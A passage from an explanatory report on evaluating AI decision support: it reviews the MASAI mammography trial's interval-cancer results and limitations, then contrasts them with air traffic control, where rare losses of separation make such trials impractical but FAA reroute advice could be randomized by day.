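| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI support was at most 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48.

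This trial provides by far the strongest evidence from the four releases. Random assignment means differences between patients are unlikely to explain the result. The trial also tested the radiologists and the software together, so the researchers didn't have to estimate how often radiologists would accept bad advice. Nor did they have to identify each of the software's errors, because any dangerous increase in missed cancers should have shown up in the totals.

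The result comes from one country, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists, and a less experienced radiologist working alone might miss more. Two years is too short to show whether fewer women die. The interval-cancer results also came almost five years after the first patient, and developers release new versions much more often. A hospital that installs a later version has to show that the trial's findings still apply to that version.

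Air traffic services can't use MASAI's design to compare their worst outcomes, because those outcomes are too rare. MASAI's control group had 93 interval cancers, which was barely enough for a useful comparison. If controllers working alone caused two serious losses of separation in 100,000 hours, as in the earlier example, it would take 4.65 million hours to record 93. That is about 40 years with all 32 of the London centre's sectors open ten hours a day.

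Delays are common enough to study with a randomized trial. The FAA could choose at random the days on which local managers receive SMART's recommendations, then compare delays across all flights on days with and without them. A few months of this would give a much better estimate of the time saved than an average over 180 reroutes. The FAA could also compare the number of overloaded sectors on those days, as a first check on whether the advice does harm.
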